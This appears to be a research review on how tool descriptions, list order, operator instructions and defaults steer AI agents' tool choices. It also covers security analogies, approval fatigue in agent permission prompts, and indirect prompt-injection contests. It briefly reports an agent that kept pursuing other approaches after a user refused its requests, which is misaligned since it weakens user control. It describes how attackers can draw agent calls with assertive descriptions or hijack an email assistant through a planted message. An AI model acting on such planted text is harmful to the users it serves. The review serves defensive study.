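*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) compared ordinary sales language with checkable claims in tool descriptions. In the main experiment, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two tools. Wang added four kinds of praise to one tool's description: superlatives, claims of popularity, expert endorsements and promises of delighted users. Together, they raised that tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points, from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. A checkable specification, such as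 the resolution of a weather forecast, did no better than this praise for mini and worse for nano.

Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then repeated the test on held-back tasks. The combined praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. The figures are provisional because independent raters had not finished checking that the praise contained no factual claims.

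### The first tool in the list

A tool may gain an advantage from being listed first, even if its publisher writes nothing to promote it. When Wang gave the models two identical descriptions, each tool's share of the choices was about 72 percentage points higher when it came first, roughly the difference between 86% and 14%. Faghih and colleagues had found a similar bias in older models. Given two identical tools, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80% of cases and the second in 14%, while Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second.

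The bias doesn't always favour the top of the list. In an earlier, exploratory study that Wang also reports, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral descriptions in only 21% of trials. An operator who moved a preferred tool to the top could therefore reduce its use.

These large numbers come from cases where the model had little else to go on. When a tool covered the wrong region or language for the request, neither of Wang's two main models ever chose it, whether or not it was praised. In those cases, nano also showed no preference for either position. The models handled numerical limits less well. When a tool's limit was too low for the task, such as an email service that could reach three people when the user had 120 recipients, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%.

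So a publisher may be able to use a few words to draw calls away from a competing tool with the same function, but a weather service for Norway probably can't attract requests about Nairobi. An attacker's best opportunities are tools that many agents already need and that several publishers offer in nearly identical form.

### What models choose without instructions

An instruction has the most effect when it asks for something the model wouldn't have done anyway. To estimate that effect, an operator needs to know what the model does without the instruction.

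Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 requests such as "i need a database, what should i use", without naming any product. They used three Claude models and four small software projects, and reset the project after each request. They could identify a main choice in 2,073 of the responses. Some products won almost every time:

- GitHub Actions, which automates testing and releases, took 94% of the choices in its category.
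- Stripe took 91% for payments.
- The hosting service Vercel took 100% for the two web projects written in JavaScript or TypeScript, while another host, Railway, took 82% for the Python project.

The wording of the request mattered less than the project. Claude Code's choice was 76% stable across five ways of asking for the same kind of product. In 12 of the 20 categories, it often wrote its own code instead of using an outside product, and this made up 12% of all choices.

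Amplifying, the company behind this research, later repeated the test on two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. According to its report *What Fable Actually Chooses*, custom code rose to 21.4% of choices for Fable 5 and 20.5% for Opus 4.8. Both models now chose GitHub Actions and Stripe every time in those tools' categories. Redis, which stores data that an application needs quickly, had previously led its category with 42%, but Fable 5 wrote its own substitute in 57% of cases. A model update could therefore change where a coding agent's traffic goes, even if the operator's instructions stay the same.

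These figures warrant caution. Amplifying sells private benchmarks to software vendors that want agents to choose their products, so it benefits if vendors believe that agents' preferences matter and that vendors can change them. In the first study, Claude Code also read and classified its own answers. The researchers counted the products an agent built into a project rather than its tool calls. An agent that chooses Stripe for a shop's payments won't necessarily keep sending requests to Stripe while it works.

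Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured preferences for callable tools more directly. They gave six models 300 requests without a list of available tools and sampled ten answers to each request. On average, a model named its most frequent choice of tool for a request in 61% to 78% of the samples. The answers of a model with no expectations should have varied much more.

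These expectations cause errors when they don't match the tools on offer. When the researchers replaced the correct tool with an equivalent under a different name, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of choosing a wrong or nonexistent tool rose from 23% to 50%. The error rates of four stronger, more recent models rose from 4–9% to 20–31%. In a related test on the six models, errors were more common when the model's original preference was stronger.

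An operator's instruction can run into the same problem. Suppose the support company's documentation tool has an odd internal name, where the model would predict something like "search_docs". Even if the company tells the agent to check the documentation first, some calls might fail or go to a more familiar tool. Writing the tool's exact name in the instruction might help, but Qi and colleagues didn't test that.

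### How instructions compare with the other influences

How much traffic an instruction can add also depends on how often the agent already chooses the named tool. Claude Code chose GitHub Actions in 94% of the relevant cases, so an instruction to use it could add at most 6 percentage points. GitLab CI, a competitor, was never its main choice, so an instruction to use GitLab CI could in principle move nearly all of the traffic.

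The experiments on descriptions and list order are easier to compare. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools, it used each one correctly in about 47% of cases, averaged over the two positions. The assertive sentence raised a tool's rate to 78%, a gain of 31 points. In Wang's study, combined praise added about 43 points, and being listed first instead of second added 72.

None of the figures for instructions can be compared exactly with that scale. The general encouragement in *Mind the GAP* moved most models by a modest 5 to 15 points, but it named no tool and the basic prompt already favoured tool use. The effect of mentioning uv looks much larger. If agents spread those 1.6 calls evenly, nearly every task included one, compared with fewer than one task in a hundred without the mention. But a few tasks with many calls could produce the same average, and some of the difference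 comes from the projects themselves. Naming a specific tool can probably have an effect at least as large as good advertising, while a general request to use tools probably has a smaller and less predictable one.

Operator instructions may also affect more tasks than praise or list order, which mattered mostly when two tools were about equally suitable. An instruction to "always" use a tool applies to every task, including those for which the tool is useless. The rise in forbidden calls on harmless tasks suggests that models follow such wording even when it doesn't help. If so, the support company's agent would call the documentation tool during billing questions, which a better description of that tool would probably not have caused.

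Two of these studies tested an operator's text against a competing influence, and the text worked poorly in both. In Wang's exploratory study, a system prompt warned five models that some tools were commercial partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the heavily advertised tool 12 percentage points less often, but the other four models hardly changed. Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories, which cut the share of critical settings that got worse from 50% to 33%. That was still far above the 7% they measured with neutral memories.

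These results don't show that descriptions beat instructions, because both prompts asked the model to discount something and neither told it which tool to use. Wang's warning also didn't identify the commercial partners. When Wang put a "Sponsored" label on the advertised tool, four of the five models chose it 26 to 34 points less often. A direct order to use the other tool might have worked even better.

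Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by taking Faghih and colleagues' pairs of identical tools, naming one in the system prompt, adding the assertive sentence to the other's description, and counting the calls to each with the tools listed in both orders. The result matters because an attacker who publishes a tool can write its description but usually can't change the operator's system prompt. If the system prompt has the stronger effect, the support company's instruction protects it from rival tools with assertive descriptions but makes the documentation server a more predictable target. If the description has the stronger effect, an attacker could draw calls away from the documentation server with one sentence, and the company would find out only by checking which tools its agent had called.

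## Experiments on default options, with people and with language models

An operator who tells an agent to try the documentation first makes a choice for the agent. Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond when someone makes a choice for them. Their best-known finding is the default effect, the tendency of people to take whatever option applies unless they actively choose another. Language models show it too, often more strongly than people do. But an instruction is closer to an order than to a default, which limits what operators can learn from these experiments.

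### Why people keep defaults

The simplest explanation is that keeping a default takes no effort, while changing it may mean filling in a form or thinking about something unpleasant. A default can also look like a recommendation, because people may assume that whoever set it had a good reason. Researchers call this implied endorsement.

The remaining explanation treats the default as a reference point. People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. Leaving a pension plan that already takes 3% of an employee's pay feels like losing savings, while joining one feels like losing take-home pay, so the employee has a reason to keep the default in either case.

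Which explanation is right matters because they lead to different predictions about software. An agent doesn't put off paperwork, so procrastination wouldn't make it keep a default, but it might well treat a preselected option as advice.

### Organ donors and retirement savers

The standard example of a default effect is an online experiment that the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003. They asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined living in a state where people were donors only if they signed up, and 42% agreed to donate. In a second group, everyone was a donor unless they opted out, and 82% stayed in. A third group had no default, and 79% chose to donate. Anyone could change their status with one click, so physical effort explains little of the gap.

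Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries and found that 4% to 28% of people had opted in where they had to, while 86% to nearly 100% had not opted out where the law presumed consent. The Netherlands, an opt-in country of 15.8 million people, had sent out more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register, with no effect on the consent rate.

The effect on actual donations was much smaller, since families may still object and doctors may hesitate to rely on a default. They estimated that presumed consent raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a later review, likewise treats presumed consent as one factor among many. An agent's calls to a tool are a bit like donor registrations, in that an instruction might change the number of calls a great deal and the number of successful attacks much less.

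The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically in 1998. Of the employees hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, even though the earlier group had had more time to join. The default also affected how employees saved. The company set the automatic contribution at 3% of pay and put the money in a low-risk fund, and many employees kept both settings, although hardly anyone had chosen that combination when they had to sign up themselves.

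### The average effect and the dispute over it

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with a total of 73,675 participants. On average, a default shifted decisions by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If two options are otherwise equally popular, this means roughly 63% of people choose an option when it is the default, and 37% choose it when the other option is the default.

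That interval shows how precisely they estimated the average, but individual studies varied far more. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, point out that about 98% of the variation in the meta-analysis came from real differences between studies rather than chance, and that many studies found no effect or a negative one. Jachimowicz and colleagues explain some of this variation, finding larger effects where people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

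Unpublished studies raise a bigger doubt. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without removing any option. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the data in a reply the same year. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average fell to 0.04, and they could not rule out an effect of zero.

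Correcting for publication bias weakens the case for defaults less than for most other nudges. Maier and colleagues found the corrected evidence inconclusive for the broader group of nudges that includes defaults, whereas it pointed towards no effect for the other groups. Some defaults clearly have large effects, since publication bias can't explain a 37-point difference in one company's own records. But it may well have inflated the average of 0.68, which draws on the same kind of published research.

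### The hidden-basket game

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) ran an early test of whether agents respond in the same way. They took a game that other researchers had designed for people and turned it into text. The player sees a table of baskets that contain different numbers of each prize. The value of each prize is visible, but the numbers are hidden. If prize A is worth 19 points and prize B is worth 11, a basket with eight As and two Bs scores 174. Revealing a number usually takes two points off the player's score, so the player has to decide how many are worth revealing before choosing a basket.

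In half of the games in the default experiment, the game offered the player the basket with the most prizes in total before showing any numbers. The player could accept it or play as usual. In a separate experiment, the game suggested a basket either at the start or after the player had chosen one. When the suggestion came at the start, the game picked the basket at random and revealed its largest number for free.

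Cherep and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared them with the original human players.

| How often players chose the basket | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default basket, when the game did not offer it | 51% | close to people for most models |
| Default basket, when the game offered it | 88% | 89–100% |
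| Basket suggested at the start | 37% | 62–99% |

GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took the default every time. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the default basket held the most prizes and accepting it used up no points. The three models averaged 179.5 points in games with a default, compared with 174.9 for people.

The early suggestions are stronger evidence of a weakness because the game chose those baskets at random. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o scored 171 points, about as well as people. With an early suggestion, its score fell below 159, while people's stayed at 172. The suggestion seems to have made it stop looking.

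Gemini 1.5 Pro was one exception. It turned down every default when first offered it, but usually chose the same basket after playing on. When a suggestion came after the player had already chosen, Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini switched to it only 13% and 15% of the time, compared with 34% for people. Most of the other models still switched more often than people did, even to a worse basket.

Cherep and colleagues also tried two common remedies. They asked the models to reason step by step and, separately, put 12 games played by people into the prompt. The examples made some models buy information more as people do, but neither remedy removed the sensitivity to nudges. The researchers suspected that one cause might be sycophancy, a habit of pleasing users that models pick up from human feedback in training, but they didn't test this.

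### Newer models in an online shop

The models in the basket game are now old, and newer ones reason at much greater length. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested 3,600 agents built on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the three companies. Each agent used a web browser to buy six groceries from a simulated shop, choosing between two products in each category. The researchers switched which product they promoted, so that an agent unaffected by the nudge would pick the promoted product half the time.

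When the shop preselected a product, agents kept it in about 92% of cases with reasoning turned off and 86% with reasoning set to high. When the shop instead labelled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction, agents chose it in 96% of cases without reasoning and 98% with it. Following that label may be sensible for a shopper who knows little else about the products, but keeping a product only because it was preselected is harder to justify.

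Results varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 84% of the preselected products without reasoning but only 48% with it, about what chance would produce. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all of them in both settings. Smaller models generally kept the defaults more often than larger ones.

Some of the same researchers repeated the test on three "decision models", which only pick from a list of options and don't write text, making them fast and cheap to run. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models kept the preselected product in 97.5% to 99.9% of cases and chose the one with the satisfaction label in 75% to 96%. The task wording and browser software differed slightly from the earlier experiment, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. The result could matter for tool traffic because developers use such models to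 decide which tool should handle a request.

Most of these choices were close to a coin toss without the nudge. Nudges have more effect on such choices, as Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) show in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. They had agents based on 17 models choose between pairs of products in a web shop, and added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product in each pair. With GPT-5, these lines raised a product's chance of selection by 13 percentage points when the two products differed in price and customer rating, and by 53 points when price and rating were equal. For people, the increase was 10 points when the products differed. Praise and list order worked in much the same way in the experiments on tool choice.

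### Which explanations carry over to models

Saving effort is a doubtful explanation for why an agent keeps a default. Keeping a preselected product saves it a click, and a model might have learned in training to finish tasks in few steps, but none of these experiments isolated that effect. A tendency to avoid effort would also make an agent less likely to follow most workflow instructions. For example, the support company's agent has to make an extra call to open the documentation, and an agent that avoided work would skip it.

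Loss aversion looks weak in language models. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine models to choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble with even odds, and estimated how heavily each model weighed a loss against an equal gain. A value of 1 means no loss aversion, and people usually score around 2. The models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports values of about 1 for Qwen3 models that reason before answering. These tests are indirect because none of the gambles had a default, but they give little reason to think a model would keep a default for fear of losing something.

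A model can still imitate the human pattern if its prompt describes that pattern. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 text from scientific papers on loss aversion and then offered them bets. The more loss aversion a paper reported in people, the more the models showed, even though the text called it a bias. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) tested the status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Its GPT agents reproduced the bias accurately when told to act like people and exaggerated it when told to act with biases. Both results suggest that a model's biases depend partly on what else is in the prompt.

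Endorsement is the explanation most likely to carry over to models. Models responded strongly to satisfaction labels, to suggestions and, in Faghih and colleagues' experiments, to claims that a tool was actively maintained. A model could easily read an instruction naming a tool as the operator's endorsement of it. But endorsement can't be the only explanation. The decision models followed an unexplained preselection more often than an explicit statement that customers liked the product, which would be odd if a default only implied a recommendation.

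### Where an instruction differs from a default

Unlike a default, which takes effect when the chooser does nothing, a workflow instruction takes effect only when the agent does something, such as calling the documentation server. Developers such as OpenAI train models to follow instructions closely, so an agent might obey the support company's instruction without treating the documentation as a recommended source.

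In a follow-up to the 17-model shopping study, Cherep, Ma and colleagues gave six of the models a task that included a sentence about the user. When the agents were told that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, a label saying that experts recommended a product lost nearly all its effect. When they were told that the user highly valued such recommendations, they chose the labelled product almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings.

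That sentence described a user's preference rather than ordering the agent to use a tool, so it is only partly comparable to an operator's instruction. It also worked much better than Wang's warning about commercial partners, possibly because the models had to infer what to do from the warning, whereas the shopping agents were given the user's preference. An agent instructed to check the documentation first has even less to infer.

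Someone given a default can also drop it when it plainly doesn't fit, whereas an agent told to "always" use a tool may keep using it anyway. Experiments on defaults will therefore understate how far an instruction shifts traffic if models mostly obey, especially in tasks where the named tool is a poor choice. They will overstate the shift if a model ignores the instruction or reacts against it, as DeepSeek V3.2 did when a system prompt encouraged it to use tools. None of these studies measured the difference by giving the same agents the same tool once as a default and once as an instruction.

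### What the human evidence can and can't predict

Preselecting or recommending an option usually makes people choose it more often, and the effect is in the same direction for most models. An operator can therefore reasonably expect a tool named in its instructions to receive more calls, even without measurements.

They also suggest that choices nobody examines tend to last, which applies most directly to the people who run agents. A developer who pastes a vendor's suggested line into a context file has little reason to look at it again while the agent seems to work, in the same way that many employees stayed at the 3% their company had picked. The support team may also leave its line in place long after fixing the outdated answers that prompted it. This is an inference from studies of other decisions, but it doesn't assume that machines behave like people.

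The agent itself keeps following the instruction for a more mechanical reason, because the model reads it again in every session. A person who opened the documentation for fifty billing questions and found nothing would probably stop, but an agent without memory of earlier sessions will open it again for the fifty-first.

The human evidence is least useful for estimating the size of the effect in models. In Halimeh and colleagues' shop, all six models were susceptible to preselection, but to different degrees. With reasoning turned off, preselecting a product raised its share of choices by about 50 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 34 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Setting reasoning to high eliminated the effect for Gemini but did not change it for Claude Haiku. Halimeh and colleagues also warn that companies update models without changing their names, so an operator who measures the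 effect today may get a different result from a model with the same name a few months later.

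## Security studies of default settings, recommended steps and approval prompts

Security researchers study defaults that attackers are trying to exploit, and they have recorded what attackers do when a default changes. The experiments on defaults in games, shops and pension plans involved no attackers. Nearly all of the security research concerns people and ordinary devices, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy.

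### Factory passwords and the Mirai botnet

Many cameras, video recorders and home routers have shipped with a standard username and password that their owners never changed. In 2016, malware called Mirai used these logins to build a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that one attacker can command. Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked its growth over seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*.

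A device infected with Mirai contacted internet addresses more or less at random. When another device answered, Mirai tried ten logins picked from a list of 62. If one worked, a separate program installed Mirai on the new device, which then began searching too. Each visit had only about a one-in-six chance of including any particular login, but the growing botnet made a great many visits.

Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. The botnet then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices and briefly reached 600,000 in late November. That was enough to flood a security journalist's website with more than 600 gigabits of traffic per second.

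A handful of manufacturers, including Dahua, Huawei and ZTE, made many of the devices in the botnet that Antonakakis and colleagues could identify, though they could determine a device's type or maker from only 31.5% of the responses they collected. A manufacturer's default password affected every customer who kept it, and the attackers needed only one short list of passwords to reach them all.

Passwords explain only part of the outbreak. It reached its peak of 600,000 infections after a variant began exploiting a flaw in the remote management of routers. Mirai's descendants are still active. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, they produced the third most common type of network-layer flooding attack in Cloudflare's report for early 2025.

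A line that thousands of operators copy from a vendor's setup page is like a factory password in that it makes separate organisations behave alike. Mirai shows that real attackers exploit such uniformity.

The comparison is also weak because a factory password lets an attacker in, whereas an instruction to consult a documentation server gives an outsider no access to that server. Mirai searched the internet indiscriminately, so it is not evidence that attackers look for the most heavily used target. The closest equivalent for agents would be a widely copied instruction that names a source anyone can edit.

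### How attackers responded when Microsoft blocked macros

Macros are small programs inside Office documents. For years, attackers emailed documents with harmful macros and persuaded the recipients to enable them. In October 2021, Microsoft announced that it would block an older kind of Excel macro by default. In February 2022, it announced that it would do the same for VBA macros, the main kind, in files from the internet.

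Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* compares the email campaigns that the security company's researchers analysed in October 2021 with those of June 2022:

| Attachment | Change in use |
|---|---|
| Office documents with macros | down about 66% |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts, combined | up nearly 175% |
| ISO files, one type of container | up more than 150% |
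| Windows shortcuts alone | up 1,675% |

The last figure probably reflects a very low starting point. Computer Weekly reports that the number of campaigns using VBA macros fell from just under 70 to just over 21.

Attackers liked container files because they got around Office's block on macros. Windows labels a file that comes from the internet, and Office uses the label to decide whether to block macros. If an attacker packed a document inside an ISO file, the container received the label but the document inside did not. Other attackers stopped using macros and put a malicious program directly in the container.

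Some attackers seem to have moved away from macros before they had to. Microsoft only began introducing its default macro blocks during 2022. In July, just after the period Proofpoint measured, it briefly reversed the VBA block following customer complaints, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*. Wixey of Sophos, another security company, described a similar move towards archives and disk images in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*.

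These figures count campaigns rather than victims, so they can't show whether the block reduced total harm. A single large group can also distort them. Use of the older Excel macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware sent more campaigns that month. Still, Microsoft's decision probably caused much of the shift, given the timing and the way containers evaded the block.

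Changing an instruction may therefore also change attack rates on the other surfaces. Suppose the support company redirects its agent from a public forum to documentation that only staff can edit. Someone who had been planting text in the forum might start submitting hostile support tickets instead.

However, attackers are less likely to respond to one company's edit than to Microsoft's announcement, which publicized a change affecting a huge number of users. Few outsiders would notice a new line in a private system prompt. The comparison fits better when the vendor of a coding agent changes a default for all its users.

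### Where developers get their code

Developers who look up a programming problem often copy the answer they find, so the source they use affects the security of what they build. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*, tested this with 54 Android developers, most of them students. Participants had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four programming tasks, such as storing a user's password on a phone. One group could use only Android's official documentation, another only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, a third only two books, and a fourth any source. The researchers didn't mention security when they introduced the tasks.

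| Permitted source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |

Among working solutions, 85.7% were secure in the official documentation group and 51.4% in the Stack Overflow group, but each group produced 18 secure working solutions. Official documentation users completed only 40% of their tasks, compared with 67% for Stack Overflow users. The official documentation therefore seems to have improved the secure share mainly because developers using it failed to finish tasks that they would have solved insecurely with Stack Overflow.

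Visit counts can mislead, as the free-choice group shows. Excluding Google searches, official documentation made up 50% to 85% of the pages opened by nearly every developer in the group. Yet their code was closer in security to that of the Stack Overflow group. Acar and colleagues noticed that these developers spent time reading the official pages, then often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow as the deadline approached.

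An agent told to check the documentation first may search the web if the documentation doesn't solve the problem, and act on what it finds there. Most of its calls would go to the documentation, but the web results could have more influence on what it does, and an operator who only counted calls would miss this.

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) trained a program to classify security-related snippets from Stack Overflow and then searched 1.3 million Android apps for copies. They found such snippets in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps, or nearly 200,000, contained at least one insecure snippet. Most of these insecure apps had copied flawed code for deciding whether to trust a server's security certificate. Insecure versions of this code appeared in 183,268 apps and secure versions in only 441.

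Few of these developers can have wanted insecure code, but security is easy to overlook when nobody asks for it. In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Alena Naiakshina and colleagues (2018) had 40 computer science students build a login system. Of the 20 students told to store passwords securely, 14 tried to, compared with two of the other 20. Operators may also be failing to ask for security, since few of the context files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues analysed state any security requirements.

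### Steering developers towards safer examples

Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, found that for more than 99% of the insecure encryption examples on Stack Overflow, another post on the site served the same purpose securely. They built a version of the site that warned about insecure code, recommended alternatives and displayed a reminder when someone copied an insecure snippet. They gave five programming tasks to 27 people, 16 of whom used the modified site.

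The people who used it wrote significantly more secure code, but the benefit varied by task. For generating an encryption key, 84.6% of their solutions were secure, compared with 40% in the control group. For checking a server's certificate, the figures were 76.9% and 33.3%. In two other tasks, fewer than half of their solutions were secure. In one, every insecure solution came from a snippet the site had clearly marked as insecure. In the other, four insecure solutions reused code the site had recommended by mistake.

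Those four solutions show operators the risk of recommending a flawed example. Once people had reason to trust the green box around a recommended example, they carried its error into their own work. A model that treats a named source as endorsed might do the same, although this study didn't test that.

A later experiment changed only the order of search results, which is closer to telling an agent where to look first. *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021) studied 218 developers. One group got ordinary Google results, and the other got results with secure examples moved up and insecure ones moved down. Neither group saw a warning or a recommendation. Of the clicks on results that the researchers had rated for security, 84.3% led to insecure code in the ordinary group, compared with about a third in the reordered group.

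The developers' code improved much less than their choice of which results to click. Being in the group with safer results had no significant effect by itself, but it helped people who searched more often. In that group, people who searched more than the median averaged 1.9 secure solutions out of three, while the ordinary group averaged about 1.6 regardless of how much they searched. Since people chose how much to search, the frequent searchers may also have been more diligent. Only about a quarter of the people who began the study finished it.

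These results support naming a trustworthy source in an agent's instructions and stating any security requirement explicitly. They also suggest that redirecting an agent's calls could change its behaviour much less than the call log implies. But the insecure snippets were honest mistakes. An attacker who controls a page can tailor it to the agent, so a single visit may do far more damage than an ordinary bad example.

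### Browser warnings that favour the safe choice

When a web browser can't confirm that a connection is private, it shows a warning and lets the user turn back or continue. Google's researchers wanted Chrome users to understand this warning, or at least to obey it. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote the text in plain language and redesigned the page. The button that led back to safety became bright blue, and users had to click "Advanced" to find the link for continuing.

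In a 2014 experiment, Chrome showed users of its pre-release editions different versions of a warning, each more than 4,000 times. People turned back 30.9% of the time with the old warning, 32.1% with new text in the old layout, and 58.3% with both the new text and a new layout. After Google released the redesign to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

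People obeyed the new warning because of its layout, without really understanding its explanation. In a separate survey, 49.2% of respondents correctly chose which of two possible consequences would follow from ignoring the warning, about the same as if they had guessed.

This suggests that making the safe choice easy and prominent in an agent's approval prompt will help more than adding an explanation. But the improvement may have lasted because browser warnings are rare. Felt and colleagues estimated that most people saw one a month or fewer.

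In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week and found that people paid less attention to warnings with repeated exposure. Their attention partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed permission warnings on phones. Changing the appearance of the warnings slowed the decline. A coding agent can produce more permission requests in an afternoon than the number of browser warnings most Chrome users would see in a year.

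### How often people approve an agent's requests

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

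A high approval rate is compatible with careful review. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are willing to say no, but they may reject a plan because they dislike its design, not because it is unsafe.

In a controlled study by Anthropic, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

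Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, because it was replacing manual approval with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, because mistakes in a test environment had no consequences for them, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Some of the decline within sessions could also come from differences between testers, if those who worked fastest saw the most requests. Even so, these factors cannot explain the whole gap between 13.6% and reliable review.

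People also approve bad requests for reasons other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions without being asked each time. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. The paper's example is a request to run a project's setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

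Vendors have begun to reduce approval requests. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode unless the user or an administrator chose another default. According to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, cut requests by 84%. This approach works only if the sandbox's limits are correct. Users can also pre-approve commands, which reduces interruptions but lets the agent do more without review.

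*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, criticizes the choice that vendors offer. Often, users' only alternative to approving actions themselves is an automated reviewer they have little or no control over.

### How an instruction can tire the person approving calls

A workflow instruction can increase the number of approval requests even if every extra call is harmless. In the earlier example, the support company's new instruction raised the combined number of documentation calls and web searches from 0.6 to 1.7 per task. If an employee had to approve each of these calls, 30 tasks would produce 51 requests instead of 18.

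If support staff tire as Anthropic's testers did, the employee would be much less likely to stop a fraudulent refund at the end of those 30 tasks than before the company added the line. No one has tested this with support staff, and refund requests may be easier to judge than shell commands. But some decline is plausible, so an instruction could make attacks through the refund tool more likely to succeed without changing how often the agent uses it.

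Employees also learn little from a request to approve a read. The request appears before the agent opens the page, so they can see which page it will open but not whether someone has hidden an instruction there. OpenAI's advice to have a person approve even reads therefore adds many requests of little use when an operator instruction sends the agent to the same tool in every task. If staff approved only refunds and account changes, the operator instruction would add no requests unless it led the agent to attempt more of these.

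An agent can keep sending permission requests after the user has tired of answering them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these requests, one interviewee described refusing several, after which the agent carried on with a different approach. The interviewee could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit they had tried to set. An agent with a standing instruction to use a particular tool might likewise keep looking for ways to use it, and each attempt could bring another request to someone who has already answered dozens.

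## Tests of how often attacks succeed on each surface

When the people supervising an agent approve nearly everything, safety depends heavily on whether the model itself resists hostile text. Developers and outside researchers now test this on many of the leading models. Even for a single model, the success rate of indirect prompt injection can range from 0% to nearly 80%, depending on the surface and the number of attempts. For example, according to VentureBeat's February 2026 summary of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), attackers never succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts.

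### How a test works

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that involved several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000.

Each of the 41 scenarios starts with an ordinary task. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker has to make the assistant mark a different email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checks whether the assistant took the harmful action. A language model then judges whether the assistant's reply to the user reveals the attack. In most scenarios, an attack has to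 pass both checks.

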